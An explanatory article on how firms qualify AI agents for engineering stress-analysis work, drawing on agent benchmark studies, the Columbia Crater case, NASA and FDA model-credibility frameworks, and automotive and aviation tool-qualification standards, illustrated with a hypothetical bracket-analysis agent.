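# How an AI agent is qualified for a new scope of engineering work

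## What does it mean to qualify an AI agent for engineering work?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a code editor or an engineering program. Qualifying an agent means gathering and judging evidence that it is fit for a stated class of work before anyone relies on it for that work. Engineers have long qualified simulations, software tools and inspection systems in the same way, and most of the vocabulary comes from that practice.

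### What an engineering agent does

Many published engineering agents carry out finite element analysis, a standard way to compute the stresses in a solid part. An engineer divides the part's shape into small elements (the mesh) and states what the part is made of, where it is held and what pushes on it. A program called a solver then computes how each element deforms and how much stress it carries.

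A small job might involve an aluminium strip 20 mm wide and 2 mm thick, with a 5 mm hole in the middle. One end is fixed, a force of 500 newtons pulls on the other, and the strip must not deform permanently.

The agent starts by reading the requirement. *FeaGPT* (Qi, Xu and Chu, 2025) describes an agent that turns a written requirement into a structured specification. For "Aluminum 7075-T6", it retrieves a stiffness of 71.7 GPa and a yield strength (the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently) of 503 MPa. It turns "500N on right edge" into a force with a size, a place and a direction. The phrase doesn't give a direction, but the published specification lists the X direction, so the language model supplied it.

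Next, the agent builds the model by writing scripts that draw the strip, mesh it, and apply the force and the support. It runs the solver and reads the result. Away from the hole, the stress should be 500 N divided by 40 mm², or 12.5 MPa. The stress at the edge of the hole is roughly three times that, about 40 MPa, which is far below yield. The agent then writes a report with the peak stress, the assumptions, and the conclusion that the strip holds.

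A real run has many more steps than this. The agent in *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) builds its model piece by piece. It writes a script, tries it on a temporary copy, checks the outcome, repairs what failed and only then keeps the change. On six benchmark problems, its runs took from about 500 to more than 1,100 calls to the language model. A wrong assumption near the start can affect all the later steps. When Lei and colleagues asked a language model for a cube under compression, without giving a size or a material, it immediately returned a 193-line script for a 10 mm steel cube fixed at its base. With an added stage for filling in missing requirements, the agent asked about size, material, load and supports before it built anything.

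### Configuration, scope and context of use

That added stage is software and instructions wrapped around a language model, and it changes what the agent does. Qualification therefore tests a **configuration**, meaning the model version, instructions, tools and settings that together make up the agent. *CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing one part of a configuration. The study ran 50 simple structural tasks three times each with the same solver and language models, varying only what happened after a failed run. The agent completed 69% of runs with no repair, 77% with a fixed set of repair rules, and 93% when the language model read the error log and rewrote the script, so evidence gathered on one of these configurations does not carry over to another.

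A **scope of work** is a stated class of tasks, with its inputs, methods, limits and permitted actions. A firm can build tests for "linear static stress analysis of one-piece machined brackets, from a complete drawing and load table, with no permission to alter the drawing", but "stress analysis" alone is too vague to test.

The **context of use** is the question a model or tool helps to answer, together with the role its output plays in the decision. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a 2024 webinar from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an example in which simulation and physical fatigue tests are used together to decide whether a metal implant resists fatigue fracture under its worst expected loading. Without the physical tests, the same simulation would have a new context of use, and an error in it would be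 more likely to cause a wrong decision. The guidance behind the webinar does not cover machine learning, but FDA has since proposed a framework for AI models in drug submissions in which context of use is also central.

**Qualification** produces a judgement about whether an agent is fit for the work. **Authorisation** is the recorded decision, by someone with the authority, to let the agent do the work under stated conditions. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) makes a similar distinction for simulation models. A model's "accepted use" is a proposed purpose for which an assessment found it sufficient, and its "permissible use" covers the purposes for which it is formally allowed. A firm may find an agent fit for a job and still refuse to authorise it, for instance because nobody is free to review its reports.

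**Verification** checks that a calculation or product meets its specification, and **validation** checks that a model or method matches the real world well enough for its intended use. Only validation needs real-world observations, according to the FDA webinar. An engineer could verify the strip calculation by removing the hole from the model and confirming that the solver returns the formula's value of 12.5 MPa. To validate it, the engineer would glue strain gauges to a real strip, pull it in a test rig and compare the measured strains with the computed ones. The calculation can match the formula but not the measured strains, because the real clamp twists the strip and the model doesn't include that twist.

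### Benchmarks, checks, certificates and licences

A public benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent completed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that this average doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose a steady agent always passes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while an erratic agent passes each task four times in five. Both score 80% on average. One of the paper's measures of consistency averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The steady agent gets 1 and the erratic one gets 0.36. A firm could use the steady agent and keep the 20 tasks it fails away from it, but this wouldn't work for the erratic agent, which can fail any task. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent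 gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Public benchmarks also lack the firm's own drawings and load tables. The US standards institute NIST says in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. A later NIST draft, announced in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a method for building their own tests.

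Checking a single output shows whether that output is good. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) had a language model write the program that draws a segment of an aircraft wing spar, and the result passed 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Tan points out that one acceptance doesn't show how reliable the generator is. A firm can approve each piece of work this way without ever qualifying the agent, but that approach has its own drawbacks.

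Certifying a finished product is separate from qualifying the agent that analyses it. FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the US aviation regulator for large aeroplanes, requires a structure to carry limit loads (the highest expected in service) without harmful permanent deformation, and ultimate loads (limit loads multiplied by a safety factor) without failure. A manufacturer may show this by physical test alone, so a structure can pass even if nobody has qualified a method of analysis for it. A well-qualified agent may also analyse a bracket that is too thin and correctly report that it fails. Qualification becomes relevant to certification when a manufacturer wants to use analysis instead of tests. The corresponding US rule for large helicopters, eCFR's *§ 29.307 Proof of structure*, allows analysis only for structures of a kind on which experience has shown the method to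 be reliable.

Licensing applies to a person, who takes charge of engineering work, answers for it, and has a duty to leave work outside their competence to someone qualified. A board can discipline an engineer who does not. An agent cannot answer to a board, and qualifying it does not shift any of the engineer's responsibility. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated a national position statement on AI to its licensees, though the statement is not part of Idaho law or rule.

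### The three parts of a qualification

A qualification needs a **representative test set**, a record of **failure modes** and a set of **success criteria**. The test set contains problems chosen so that their results support conclusions about the whole scope of work. A failure mode is a distinct way the agent's work can go wrong. A success criterion is a rule, fixed before testing, for deciding whether a result or a whole trial passes.

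Without a record of failure modes, the tests yield only a pass rate. The agent that Lei and colleagues built passed 16 of 18 runs. One of the failed runs obviously failed, because it ended without any result. In the other, the agent reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression, and neither its own checks nor its reviewer caught the error. This was a **silent failure**, a wrong result that raises no error and looks finished. Both runs count equally in the pass rate, although only the silent failure could have reached a drawing. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, so its failure rate may not hold for current models, but a firm that knew about the sign error would know to check for it.

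A test can mislead if its pass criteria are too weak. Lin and colleagues counted a run as completed if it produced at least one image of the results. By that measure, 77% of runs with fixed repair rules were completed, compared with 69% without repair. When a human rater scored the images for correctness and completeness, the difference between the two configurations was not statistically significant. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues (2026) tested agents that build mechanical parts in design software, then tightened the automatic checker and regraded 519 verdicts. Eighteen passes became failures, and no failures became passes. Of the 48 silent failures in that set, 17 had passed the original checker and were caught only by the stricter one.

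Setting the criteria in advance also matters. In Tan's wing-spar analysis, the computed stresses were favourably low, but the criteria, written before the run, also required evidence that the stresses had stopped changing as the mesh became finer. Some of the stresses lacked sufficient evidence, so they did not pass and went to an engineer for judgement. Anyone writing the criteria after seeing the low stresses would have been tempted to leave that requirement out.

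Strict criteria and a long list of failure modes are still of little use if the test problems don't resemble the firm's own work. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose simple shapes and state that their tasks do not represent the full complexity of industrial work. A 93% completion rate on regular beams and plates is weak evidence of how an agent will perform on a welded frame. Someone else's tests can also reveal a failure mode without showing how often it will occur in the firm's work.

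### The bracket agent

A hypothetical firm machines aluminium brackets that hold pumps and valve blocks. For a year, its AI agent has done well at writing meshing scripts, the code that divides a bracket's shape into elements. The firm's engineers now propose using the agent for linear static stress analysis of the same brackets. "Static" means the loads do not vary with time. "Linear" means deformations are small and stress stays proportional to load, so doubling the load doubles the stress.

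The agent's skill with geometry, scripts and meshes carries over, but loads, supports, material data and interpreting results are new to it. Mistakes in these new areas are much harder to notice than a bad mesh, which often makes the meshing program stop or report badly shaped elements.

Suppose a bracket has an arm 60 mm long, 30 mm wide and 6 mm thick, with a force of 1,800 N at its tip. If the force acts across the thickness of the arm, the bending stress at the root is 6FL/bh², where F is the force and L, b and h are the length, width and thickness. That comes to 600 MPa, above the 503 MPa yield strength of 7075-T6 aluminum, so the bracket bends permanently. If the agent instead applies the force along the arm, the solver still finishes without errors, but the stress it calculates is F/bh, or 10 MPa.

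Supports are also easy to get wrong. If two bolts hold the real bracket but the agent fixes its entire back face, the model will be too stiff and will hide the stress around the bolt holes. Soft, annealed 7075 aluminium yields at roughly a fifth of the stress that the T6 temper does, so if a drawing gives only "7075", the agent has to ask which temper is meant or guess. Reading the results takes judgement too, because the computed stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner keeps rising as the mesh gets finer, and the agent has to tell that artefact from a real peak.

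There is some evidence that agents need the most help with engineering intent. In 18 runs by Lei and colleagues, the reviewer made 27 corrections. All of them concerned intent, such as the direction of a load or the geometry implied by a figure, and none concerned the software. The reviewer was itself an AI model standing in for an engineer, so the finding is only suggestive. Still, it gives the firm a reason not to treat a year of good meshing scripts as evidence that an agent can do stress analysis.

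How serious a mistake would be depends on how much the decision rests on the model and what happens if the decision is wrong, two factors that the FDA webinar separates. This firm does not load-test a new bracket before releasing it for machining, so the stress report is nearly the only evidence that the bracket will hold. An overestimated stress costs money through a heavier part or a needless redesign. An underestimated stress can result in a bracket that drops a pump, wrecks the machine beneath it and injures anyone standing there. An engineer reads each report before release, but may quickly approve one that gives a stress of 10 MPa against a yield strength of 503 MPa because the margin looks so large.

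## How do engineers decide that a simulation can be trusted for a new use?

### The Crater program

In January 2003, engineers used a Boeing program called Crater to estimate how badly a piece of foam had damaged the space shuttle Columbia. The foam had broken off the external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Crater calculated how deep a piece of debris would go into the heat-resistant tiles that covered much of the shuttle's underside. The engineers concluded that the foam had not broken through. On 1 February, Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, and all seven astronauts died.

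Crater is a single equation, printed in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003):

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, and L, d and ρₚ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the part of the impact velocity at right angles to the tile's surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρₜ are the strength and density of the tile. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments.

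Engineers wrote the Crater equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, and adapted it for shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They compared it with tests in which small pieces of ice and foam struck single tiles. They didn't test large pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle. Engineers usually used Crater to judge whether ice on the fuel tank posed a threat on launch day. They first estimated the volume of the foam that hit Columbia at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest piece in the tests.

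| Property of the debris | Range with test evidence | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within range, and only its size was outside it. The equation still gives an answer for a piece that big. If shape, density and speed stay the same, it predicts that depth is proportional to diameter, so a 6-inch piece would go three times as deep as a 2-inch piece. No test had shown whether real tiles behave that way.

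Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the depth of holes in tests with small debris, so they regarded it as "conservative". Its equation also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outer layer. But the tests had shown Crater to be conservative only for small debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits, so it could have been overestimating or underestimating the damage from a large block of foam.

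The engineer who ran Crater had formal training and a certificate, but had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to this piece of foam. The engineer did not consult the more experienced users at another Boeing site.

The decisive error was in the assessment of the wing's leading edge, not in Crater's estimate for the tiles. The Board found that the foam critically damaged the leading edge and that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate for evaluating debris damage, according to findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The leading edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, and analysts assessed it with a similar formula based on tests with small pieces of ice. The formula predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the edge, and one scenario had the foam hitting it at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that the edge would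 survive because foam is less dense than ice.

Twice, the engineers got an alarming result from a tool used outside its tested range and argued that it could be dismissed. Some were uncomfortable with the reasoning about the leading edge, but nobody ran another analysis of that part of the wing. The engineers also didn't fully explain the assumptions and uncertainties to the mission managers, who declined to request pictures of the wing in orbit.

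### Acceptance criteria and limits

NASA took the Columbia findings into account when it wrote its standard for models and simulations. An interim version appeared in 2006, and the current one, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from 2024. It contains 43 requirements, most of them to record what the model is for, what it assumes, where it works and what is known to be wrong with it.

The project that uses a model sets the acceptance criteria, and a NASA Technical Authority, an official with delegated power over technical matters, must approve them. The criteria cover verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity (how much the result moves when an input changes). They also include the lowest acceptable grade on each of the scales described below. A project in a hurry therefore cannot lower the pass mark for its own model without the official's approval.

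The standard separates three ranges of inputs. The widest is set by the model's limits, beyond which it doesn't function properly. The domain of verification lies within these limits and covers the inputs for which the model is known to solve its equations accurately enough. The domain of validation covers the inputs for which its results agree with measurements or another accepted reference. A model can run smoothly outside both domains, as Crater did. More generally, a tool's **domain of validity** is the range of inputs and conditions over which there is evidence that it works.

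When the developers finish a model, they list its permissible uses, and anyone who later proposes a use has to compare it with that list. NASA doesn't forbid a use outside the list or the tested ranges, but the results must then carry a warning, which the standard calls a placard. The placard states which limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this may affect the results. For Columbia it might have read: "Debris diameter 6 inches, validated maximum 2 inches. Effect on predicted depth unknown. Do not assume that the prediction is conservative."

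The managers would have learned from such a warning that the engineers didn't know how deep the hole was, which was a good reason to ask for pictures.

### Grades from 0 to 4

NASA asks for two sets of grades. Developers complete the first set, which covers the model's capability, before they release the model. Its five factors are the quality of the data behind the model, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the development process. The second set covers the results of a particular use. Its six factors are the fit between the new use and earlier ones, the quality of the inputs, uncertainty, robustness, technical review, and process management.

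The standard illustrates the grades with a scale from 0 to 4, which projects may relabel. A grade of 0 always means insufficient evidence. The other grades work like this for three of the factors:

| Grade | Validation | Quality of the inputs | Fit with earlier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All results agree with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, over its full range | All inputs trace back to the real system and are accurate enough | Within the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
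| 3 | All important results agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | All inputs trace back to a sufficiently representative source, and the significant ones are accurate enough | Within the domain of verification, with minor differences |
| 2 | Some important results agree with measurements on a similar system | Most inputs trace back to formal documents, with estimates of uncertainty | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences |
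| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound | Some inputs trace back to informal documents | Right type of model and right purpose, but a first use or a very different one |

For the hypothetical firm's aluminium bracket with the 60 mm arm, validation gets a 1 if the engineers have a sensible finite element model but no measurements. It gets a 2 if they glue strain gauges to a similar bracket, pull it in a test rig and find that the measured strains agree with the model's. To reach 3, they would have to measure the actual bracket, mounted much as it will be in service, over much of its range of loads. For a 4, they would have to measure it in the working machine over the full range.

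Input quality has a separate grade. If the drawing gives the material as "7075" without the temper, an important input is unknown, so this grade cannot be higher than 2, even if a signed document supports every load. A good validation grade doesn't make up for this, because a well-tested model still gives the wrong margin if the engineer assumes the wrong yield strength.

Crater would have scored at most 1 on the last scale in January 2003. The foam was three times wider than the validated maximum, and nobody had used the program during a flight before.

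A model receives a grade only if it meets every condition for that grade. NASA also advises against combining grades from different factors. For example, averaging a 3 for fit and a 1 for validation into an overall 2 would hide that people have used the model in much the same way before but have never compared it with measurements.

NASA (2026) has also revised the handbook that explains how to apply the standard. The chief engineer's office approved the new version, NASA-HDBK-7009B, on 3 February 2026, so it is final even though many of its page headers still read "DRAFT". The revision adds a section on applying the existing simulation standard to AI models, which takes up about two of the handbook's 175 pages, and an appendix on writing statements of use. The handbook's advice is not binding, and the standard still sets the requirements.

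### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed a more detailed process for AI models in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). This draft guidance is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The first three steps of the process draw on ideas from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

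In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, "Drug A" can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation in a clinic for 24 hours after a dose. Some turned out to be at low risk, and the company would like to send such people home.

1. **Define the question.** Which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay?
2. **Define the context of use.** An AI model will predict each participant's risk from lab values and other data collected before the dose. Nothing else will inform the decision about where to monitor them.
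3. **Assess the model risk.** The risk is high, for reasons given below.
4. **Plan how to establish credibility.** The company describes the model, its training data and the way it will test the model. The test data must be independent of the data used to develop it, and every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together.
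5. **Carry out the plan.** FDA urges companies to discuss the plan with the agency first.
6. **Document the results,** including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.**

If the answer at step 7 is no, the company can keep the model but rely on it less by adding other evidence. It can also test more rigorously, add development data, put controls around the model, try another modelling approach, or narrow or drop the proposed use.

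FDA's examples in the draft stop at step 3 because the right tests depend on the details of each drug programme. FDA therefore doesn't specify how accurate the model for Drug A would have to be. It says that the criteria should be stricter for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, but a company has to propose and defend the actual number.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, an undated web page, still calls the guidance a draft. The page must date from January 2026 or later, because it lists the ten joint principles for AI in drug development that FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released that month. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, reports that these principles also take a risk-based approach and cover the whole life of a product. It is hard to tell when the guidance will be final. Bilodeau (2026), in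 *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, describes uncertainty about the agency's AI plans after its commissioner and chief AI officer left, though the acting commissioner has called AI a top priority.

### Model risk

In the FDA draft, model risk is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. It has two parts. **Model influence** is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. **Decision consequence** is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is. A company rates the two separately, and rates the consequence without considering how it uses the model.

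For Drug A, the model risk is high because both influence and consequence are high. The model's output is the only basis for deciding who goes home, and a participant sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from proper treatment.

The risk in FDA's other example is medium. A camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. Vials with the wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low.

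FDA gives no example of low risk, but suppose the bracket firm asks its agent to calculate the stress in a small plate that keeps dust out of a cable duct. The calculation's influence is low because an engineer will also load the first plate in a test rig before the firm makes any more. The consequence of an error is low because the plate carries almost no load and the firm would only have to scrap one plate.

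The pump brackets are a high-risk case, because the agent's report would be almost the only evidence and a failure could injure someone. If the firm load-tested every new design before release, the report's influence would fall and the risk would drop to medium, as with the vials. It wouldn't drop to low, because a falling pump would be just as dangerous.

NASA combines the same two factors in a grid with five levels of each. The highest level of influence, "controlling", means that the model is the only information available for the decision. The highest level of consequence, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent disability. Models in red squares are clear candidates for following the whole standard. In yellow squares, the project's managers and the Technical Authority decide whether to follow it, and in green squares there is no pressing need to. Every square is green when the consequences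 are negligible, even if the model is the only evidence, and no square is green when they are catastrophic. The pump bracket falls in a red square without load tests, but load tests could move it to a yellow one.

Both methods depend on judgement, and influence is easy to underestimate. An engineer's review reduces the agent's influence only if it uses evidence the agent did not provide, so the firm can't rate that influence as moderate just because an engineer reads every report. If the agent applied the force in the wrong direction, the report still shows a comfortable margin. An engineer who takes the load from the drawing and calculates the bending stress by hand would see that something is wrong.

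### What carries over to agents

Three ideas from NASA's standard and the FDA draft apply well to engineering agents, though neither document was written to qualify them. Trust in a tool for one use does not extend to its other uses. The amount of evidence should grow with the risk. The limits of the evidence should be written down where the people who rely on the results can see them.

The bracket agent's year of good meshing scripts resembles Crater's record with small debris, in that both are real evidence about a different job from the new one. A reputation for caution can mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent overestimates the stress in ten simple test brackets, and the firm's engineers come to think of it as conservative. When it reports that a more complicated bracket will fail, they may discount the warning, although nobody has checked whether it overestimates or underestimates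 stress in complicated brackets.

The second idea helps a firm decide where to spend its testing budget. The firm could let the agent analyse dust covers after a few trials but require far more trials before letting it analyse pump brackets. Schemes for qualifying software tools also require more evidence where an undetected error would do more harm.

Writing down the limits is harder for an agent than for an equation. Crater's inputs are a handful of numbers, and anyone can compare each one with its tested range. An agent's inputs include a drawing, a load table and instructions in ordinary language. The firm can set limits on some features, such as the alloy, the thickness of the arm and the size of the load. But two brackets can fall within all these limits and still differ in an important way that nobody thought to list. For example, one drawing might show the direction of the force with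 a small arrow, and the other with a note that refers to a different sheet.

An agent's results are also less repeatable than an equation's. Crater gives the same depth every time for the same inputs, so one comparison with a test shows how accurate it is for those inputs. An agent can succeed at a task and fail on the next attempt, so one correct analysis of a bracket is weaker evidence about an agent than about an ordinary simulation.

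Evidence may also cover only part of the work. When engineers build a model with a general-purpose program, NASA asks them to assess both the program and the model. The bracket model could be wrong even if the solver is excellent, because the model contains the agent's choices about loads and supports. Evidence about the solver gives engineers very little reason to trust those choices.

In an ordinary analysis, a human analyst makes them. The standard requires reports to decision makers to include the education, training and experience of the people who produced the results. From such a report, the managers in the Columbia case could have learned that the engineer running Crater had used it only twice. An agent that builds the model, runs the solver and interprets the stresses does the analyst's work, but it has no degree or years of practice to list, so a record of its performance on similar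 problems has to serve instead. FDA may be moving in this direction for medical devices. It has asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### Do good grades mean accurate results?

A team can follow every procedure, pass every review and still have a model that gives wrong results. If the grades are based on how well the team followed procedure, a high grade might be only weak evidence that the model is accurate.

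This objection has a lot of merit. Several of NASA's factors do concern the way people work. For example, a team gets a 4 for managing its development process if it uses measurements and user feedback to improve the model and the process. That probably helps, but it doesn't quantify the error in a calculated stress. NASA acknowledges that nobody can assess the credibility of results directly, and says that it chose the factors by judging which were most important. It also sets no minimum grades, so a project can use a model with low grades as long as it reports them.

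The validation grade comes closer to measuring accuracy, because it depends on a comparison with real measurements, but the project decides how close the agreement has to be. At minimum, the standard requires some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements. Suppose the measured stress in a bracket is 300 ± 10 MPa. A model that predicts 240 ± 60 MPa passes, because the two ranges overlap between 290 and 300. A model that predicts 280 ± 5 MPa fails, although its best estimate is much closer. A firm that copied only this minimum would reward vague predictions. It should also limit the size of the error, and be stricter about predicted stresses that are too low than about those that are too high.

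But a measure of accuracy isn't enough either. Crater had been compared with real impacts, and within its tested range it overestimated the damage, as the engineers thought. They wrongly applied that finding to a block of foam 400 times larger than anything in the tests. A more precise measurement of Crater's error on small debris would not have helped them, and might have made them more confident. The grade for fit with earlier uses addresses this problem without measuring accuracy.

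The firm can measure an agent's accuracy more easily than NASA could measure Crater's, because it doesn't have to fire foam at tiles. It can give the agent brackets that its engineers have already analysed and checked, and compare the stresses. Since the firm can get this direct evidence, high grades for documentation and review are a poor substitute. The grades are more useful for deciding whether the accuracy figures apply to the next job. If the agent's stresses were within 5% on forty flat brackets with one load each, the firm has evidence about that kind of bracket, but it still has to decide what to do with a curved bracket that has three loads.

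## How are software tools and inspection systems qualified?

Car and aircraft makers use software to write and check other software. A compiler, for example, translates a programmer's code into instructions that a chip can run. A faulty compiler can turn a correct braking program into a dangerous one, and a faulty testing tool can fail to detect the error. Both industries therefore have rules about how much evidence engineers need before they rely on a tool. Nuclear plant operators have a similar problem with inspections, whose results depend on people as well as instruments.

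### The automotive rule

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers software tools in part 8, clause 11. Engineers rate a tool on two scales, and the ratings apply only to one particular use of the tool. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) gives the definitions used below. Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and also works for a company that sells code-checking tools.

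**Tool impact** is TI2 if a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one that is already there. Otherwise it is TI1. **Tool error detection** describes how confident the engineers are that something in their process will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 low or unknown. Together, the two ratings give a **tool confidence level** (TCL):

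| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Tools need qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, most tools are TI2, so their TCL usually depends on error detection.

The name "confidence level" can be confusing because Bagnara describes TCL1 as low confidence, while the software maker Siemens describes it as high. Bagnara means the confidence required in the tool itself, which is low when other checks will catch its errors. Siemens means the confidence engineers can already have in the result. TCL3 is the most demanding level under either description.

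The standard lists four ways to qualify a tool. Engineers can test it against its specification, show that its makers developed it to a safety standard, evaluate the makers' development process, or point to a record of successful use. For a TCL3 tool used to build the most safety-critical systems, the standard highly recommends the first two and recommends the others less strongly.

The tests must run in the user's own environment, with the exact configuration the user will work with. Bagnara uses the programming language C to explain why. The language standard leaves 112 details up to each compiler, and many compilers let the user change some of them. If an engineer changes one compiler option without changing the code checker's settings to match, the checker may analyse a different program from the one that will run in the car. Bagnara therefore dismisses the label "certified tool" as marketing.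 A vendor can supply tests and documents, but the user is responsible for qualifying the tool for the job.

Engineers can also avoid qualifying a tool by adding checks around it. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262*, analysed 37 tools that a chip maker used to develop car software. They identified 136 uses of these tools and listed what could go wrong in each. Then they looked for checks, which detect an error after it happens, and restrictions, which prevent it, for instance by ruling out a risky feature. With the measures already in place, 11 tools needed qualification. After the team added more measures, such as having someone inspect a log of the compiler's settings, only one did. The analysis took an average of two days per tool.

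Most of these researchers worked for a company that sells software for this kind of analysis. Their ratings of the checks were also expert judgements, so the result depends on whether the checks catch as many errors as the experts expected.

### The bracket agent with and without independent checks

The hypothetical firm can borrow ISO 26262's table, although the standard doesn't apply to machined brackets. The agent's impact rating is TI2, because it could report that a weak bracket is strong enough. Its error detection rating depends on what happens to the report afterwards.

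Suppose an engineer reads the report and releases the bracket. In a second case, a technician also load-tests the first bracket of each design, using the loads on the drawing.

| Possible error | Engineer reads the report | Technician also runs a load test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent applies the force along the arm instead of across it | TD3: 10 MPa looks like a comfortable margin | TD1: the rig pushes across the arm, which bends |
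| The agent fixes the whole back face instead of two bolt holes | TD3: the stress plot looks normal | TD1: the rig holds the bracket by its two bolts |
| The agent assumes the T6 temper, but the part is made of annealed metal | TD3: the yield strength is correct for T6 | TD1: the soft bracket bends |
| **Level for the agent** | **TCL3** | **TCL1** |

The standard wouldn't require the firm to qualify the agent if the load test were done, but without that test the firm needs the strongest evidence about the agent, including tests of its exact configuration.

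Slotosch and colleagues give a tool the worst rating among its possible errors, so one good check may not change its level. A hand calculation of the bending stress would reveal a force applied in the wrong direction, but it doesn't cover the stress around the bolt holes, so the agent stays at TCL3.

The load test also has to be independent of the agent. If the technician copies the direction of the force from the agent's report, the test will repeat the agent's mistake and the bracket will pass. Slotosch and colleagues warn that duplicate software tools can have the same problem, because two compilers from different companies may contain the same faulty component. Similarly, a second agent running on the same language model may misread the same arrow on the drawing.

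The automotive table is more lenient than FDA's method, under which the pump bracket would still be a medium risk with load tests. The table has no rating for danger, which engineers consider only later, when they choose how to qualify a TCL2 or TCL3 tool. A firm that wrongly rates its checks as TD1 can therefore skip qualification for even the most dangerous product, so it should have good evidence for that rating.

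### The aviation rule

Aircraft makers follow DO-330 to qualify software tools. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) directs applicants to meet DO-330's objectives where they apply. According to the tool vendor Rapita Systems, a tool needs qualification if a manufacturer uses it to meet an objective for airborne software without verifying its output.

The amount of evidence then depends on what the tool's errors could do and how critical the software is. Level A software could cause a catastrophic accident if it failed, while a failure of level D software would have only minor effects. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* reproduces the full table of tool qualification levels (TQL), in which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

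| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the manufacturer also uses the tool's results to justify cutting other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

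A program that generates flight software falls under criterion 1, and one that checks code for violations of coding rules falls under criterion 3. If the manufacturer cites the checker's results as a reason to skip some other tests, the checker moves to criterion 2, because an error it misses is then less likely to be found later.

Partial checks of a tool's output help less in aviation than in the car industry. Slotosch and colleagues point out that the qualification level in aviation does not depend on whether later steps might catch the tool's errors. A manufacturer that fully verifies the output does not need to qualify the tool, but checking for only some errors leaves the level unchanged.

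AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* explains that DO-330 is a separate document partly so that other industries can use it. By analogy, the bracket agent falls under criterion 2, because it looks for brackets that are too weak and the firm relies on its reports instead of load tests. If the firm also let the agent thicken an arm or move a bolt hole, a mistake could go straight into the product, which would put the agent under criterion 1. For the most critical products, this would raise the level from TQL-4 to TQL-1. The rule that the agent may not alter the drawing therefore greatly reduces the evidence the firm needs.

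### Can a language model meet these rules?

Both rules predate the use of language models in engineering, and most of the automotive methods for qualifying a tool are poorly suited to them. A firm that rents a general-purpose model can't inspect the training data or evaluate how the developer built the model. A record of successful use is evidence about the version used, but developers often replace their models within months.

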